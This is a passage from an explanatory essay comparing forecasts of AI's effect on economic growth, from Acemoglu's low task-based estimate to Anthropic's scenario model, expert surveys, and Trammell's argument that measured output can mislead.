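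One of the lowest estimates comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity. His method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the amount it saves on them. We can reproduce his result with round numbers:

1. Suppose AI could do or speed up tasks that make up 20% of the economy's costs.
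2. Many of these tasks are too difficult for AI to do reliably, or not worth automating. If companies use AI for a quarter of them within ten years, it affects 5% of costs.
3. If AI makes those tasks 14% cheaper on average, total costs fall by 5% × 14%, or 0.7%.
4. Spread over ten years, that is 0.07 points a year.

The multiplication is hard to fault for small changes. If a company spends $5 of every $100 on tasks that become 14% cheaper, it saves 70 cents. But the result depends on the share of costs affected and how far they fall. If AI affected half of all costs and lowered them by 60%, the same method would give roughly 3 percentage points a year.

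Other economists have used larger numbers. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, depending on how many tasks are worth automating and how fast companies adopt AI. The IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026) estimates that AI could raise world output growth by up to 0.8 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu's method counts savings on existing tasks but leaves out new products and, most importantly, AI that produces new ideas. Suppose AI doubled research effort overnight. With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and technology otherwise growing by 1.7% a year, technology would be about 12% higher after ten years than without AI, and eventually 25% higher. These gains are many times the 0.7% from cheaper tasks, even with ideas getting harder to find at the rate measured for the American economy. Aghion and Bunel note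 that the gains they estimate are probably temporary unless AI also automates the search for ideas.

Whether the omission matters within ten years depends on how much AI raises research effort across the economy. Better tools for writing and programming won't double that effort if most research still has to wait for laboratories and trials.

### $44 trillion by 2030

In October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told finance officials in Bangkok that American output could reach about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable gives current output as $30.77 trillion, so the economy would have to grow by about 9% a year for four years. At 2.5% a year, the same increase would take almost 15 years.

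The figure comes from a model that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, built for Anthropic. They attach no probabilities to its three scenarios and say that none of them is a prediction. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives output in each, at 2025 prices:

| Scenario | US output in 2030 | Gain compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
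| Modest: AI matters about as much as the internet did | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% |
| Substantial: AI can do half of all knowledge work, but companies use it for less | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% |
| Extreme: AI is better than people at most knowledge work, and companies adopt it quickly | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% |

Korinek and colleagues say that the gain in the modest scenario is only slightly larger than Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year, half the rate that usually counts as explosive.

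Clark's explanation for such growth differs from the model's. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report.az, 2026) reports him saying that an expansion on this scale would need new industries and inventions, and that he expected all of science to speed up. In the model, nearly all the extra output comes from AI doing existing office work. Faster discovery raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical tasks.

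Clark also said in the lecture that "the singularity is here", but the model his number comes from can't produce a singularity. Korinek and colleagues left out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, and they call their estimate of AI's effect on discovery a likely lower bound. More than one economist who read a draft thought the estimate was too low. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

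Clark has been more cautious on other occasions. In 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*, he predicted growth of 3% to 5% a year and rejected forecasts of 20% to 30%. In September 2026, Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* quoted him as expecting AI to keep improving very fast but to have more difficulty spreading through the economy.

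### The warnings of 2026

In an open letter in July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers asked governments to prepare for an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". According to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026), the signers included Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Acemoglu. They wanted policymakers to prioritize research into AI's economic effects and set up some safeguards before the change arrived. Acemoglu's signature doesn't contradict his figure of 0.07 points. That figure is for a decade of adopting AI much like that of 2024, while the letter was about preparing for a larger change.

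The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is about the speed of AI progress rather than economic output. They calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers. If λ/β for AI software stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

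Chan and colleagues consider such an explosion possible and urge governments to prepare, but they list several possible obstacles. One is that leading models can take three months or more to train. Another is that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. AI can make up for this in mathematics and programming by learning from its own attempts, because a computer can check the results, but in biology it may have to wait for experiments.

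They also concede that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since companies would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations. An economist could therefore accept most of their argument about AI research and still forecast growth of 3.5%.

### Why the forecasts differ

Economists and AI experts in the survey differed little on how fast AI would improve. The economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61%, and the AI experts gave them 62%. Forecasts varied more within each group than between the two groups.

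Experts' overall growth forecasts can differ because they think different scenarios are likely or because they expect different growth in the same scenario. Karger and colleagues used the scenarios to separate the two, and found that experts disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a figure of only 5.2% for the share of the variation that comes from disagreement about AI's capabilities.

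This calculation probably understates how much capabilities matter. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, but many of the forecasts are for 2050. Two people who agree about AI in 2030 can expect very different capabilities by 2040, and the calculation counts that as a disagreement about economics.

Economists most often cited slow adoption as the reason. Electricity, cars and personal computers each took decades to raise productivity, and these economists expected AI to follow the same pattern. In the weak-links calculation, automating most of the remaining human tasks allows growth of about 21% a year if it takes ten years, but only about 4% if it takes fifty. The survey's growth forecasts for rapid AI progress are close to the 4% figure.

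However, past delays may be a poor guide to the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes AI in that scenario as able to manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive. Such AI could do much of the factory redesign that once delayed the adoption of electric motors. Some delays would remain, since companies would still have to build the new factories and customers might not trust them.

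Economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, trade wars and ageing populations. A shortage of power stations can hold growth down for years while companies build more, but it is a weaker reason to expect growth of only 3.5% in the late 2040s, two decades after the AI arrives.

Some doubted that a rich country could keep growing by 10% or more a year, because none ever has. The lack of precedent is a reasonable starting point, but lasting growth of 2% in income per person had no precedent before the nineteenth century either. Those with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on AI's contribution to research, and expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who include research in their condition for hyperbolic growth, put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI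 can broadly replace human labour.

The public's answers suggest that people base their forecasts on past growth even when their other beliefs imply a different rate. In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much more productive it would make them. When Korinek and colleagues put the median answers into their model, it produced a result close to the substantial scenario, in which the economy grows at about twice its normal rate. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked the public directly about growth, the median forecast for the late 2020s was 2.4%. Different people answered the two surveys, about half a year apart, and the model could be wrong. But repeating last year's growth rate is much easier than working out what one's expectations about AI imply for growth.

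### When growth figures mislead

Both sides could be right if AI transforms people's lives without much effect on measured output. Trammell explains how this can happen. Measured consumption growth is an average over all goods, weighted by spending, as in Nordhaus's economy of information and handicrafts.

In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food until someone invents the string quartet. If the food supply grows by 10% a year and the number of concerts by 1%, measured growth falls from 10% to 5.5% once people spend half their money on concerts. Nobody is worse off, because everyone could still spend all their money on food, and the people who choose concerts are better off.

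This is related to Baumol's effect, but the problem goes further, because measured growth can also depend on the order in which things improve. Suppose people spend 80% of their money on good 1 and 20% on good 2, and the supply of each rises by 10%. If good 2 improves first, it adds 2% to real consumption and good 1 then adds 8%, about 10% in all. Now suppose good 1 improves first and, once people have plenty of it, they spend half their money on good 2. Good 1 adds 8% and good 2 adds 5%, about 13% in all. People end up with exactly the same goods either way. (The shift in spending is exaggerated to make the difference visible.)

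The order makes no difference if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way at every income. In reality, the rich spend a smaller share of their money on food than the poor.

Trammell accepts that output is a good guide when we compare rich and poor countries, or the same country at different times. He doubts that it can tell us which of several possible technological futures would be better. He thinks that if someone telephoned from 2046 to tell us which of two futures had happened, we should often hope for the one with slower output growth. Once robots can build more robots, either output or prosperity could explode without the other.

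Several of the survey respondents with the highest forecasts had similar doubts. They wondered whether American output would still mean much in a radically changed world, or whether statisticians would include production in outer space.
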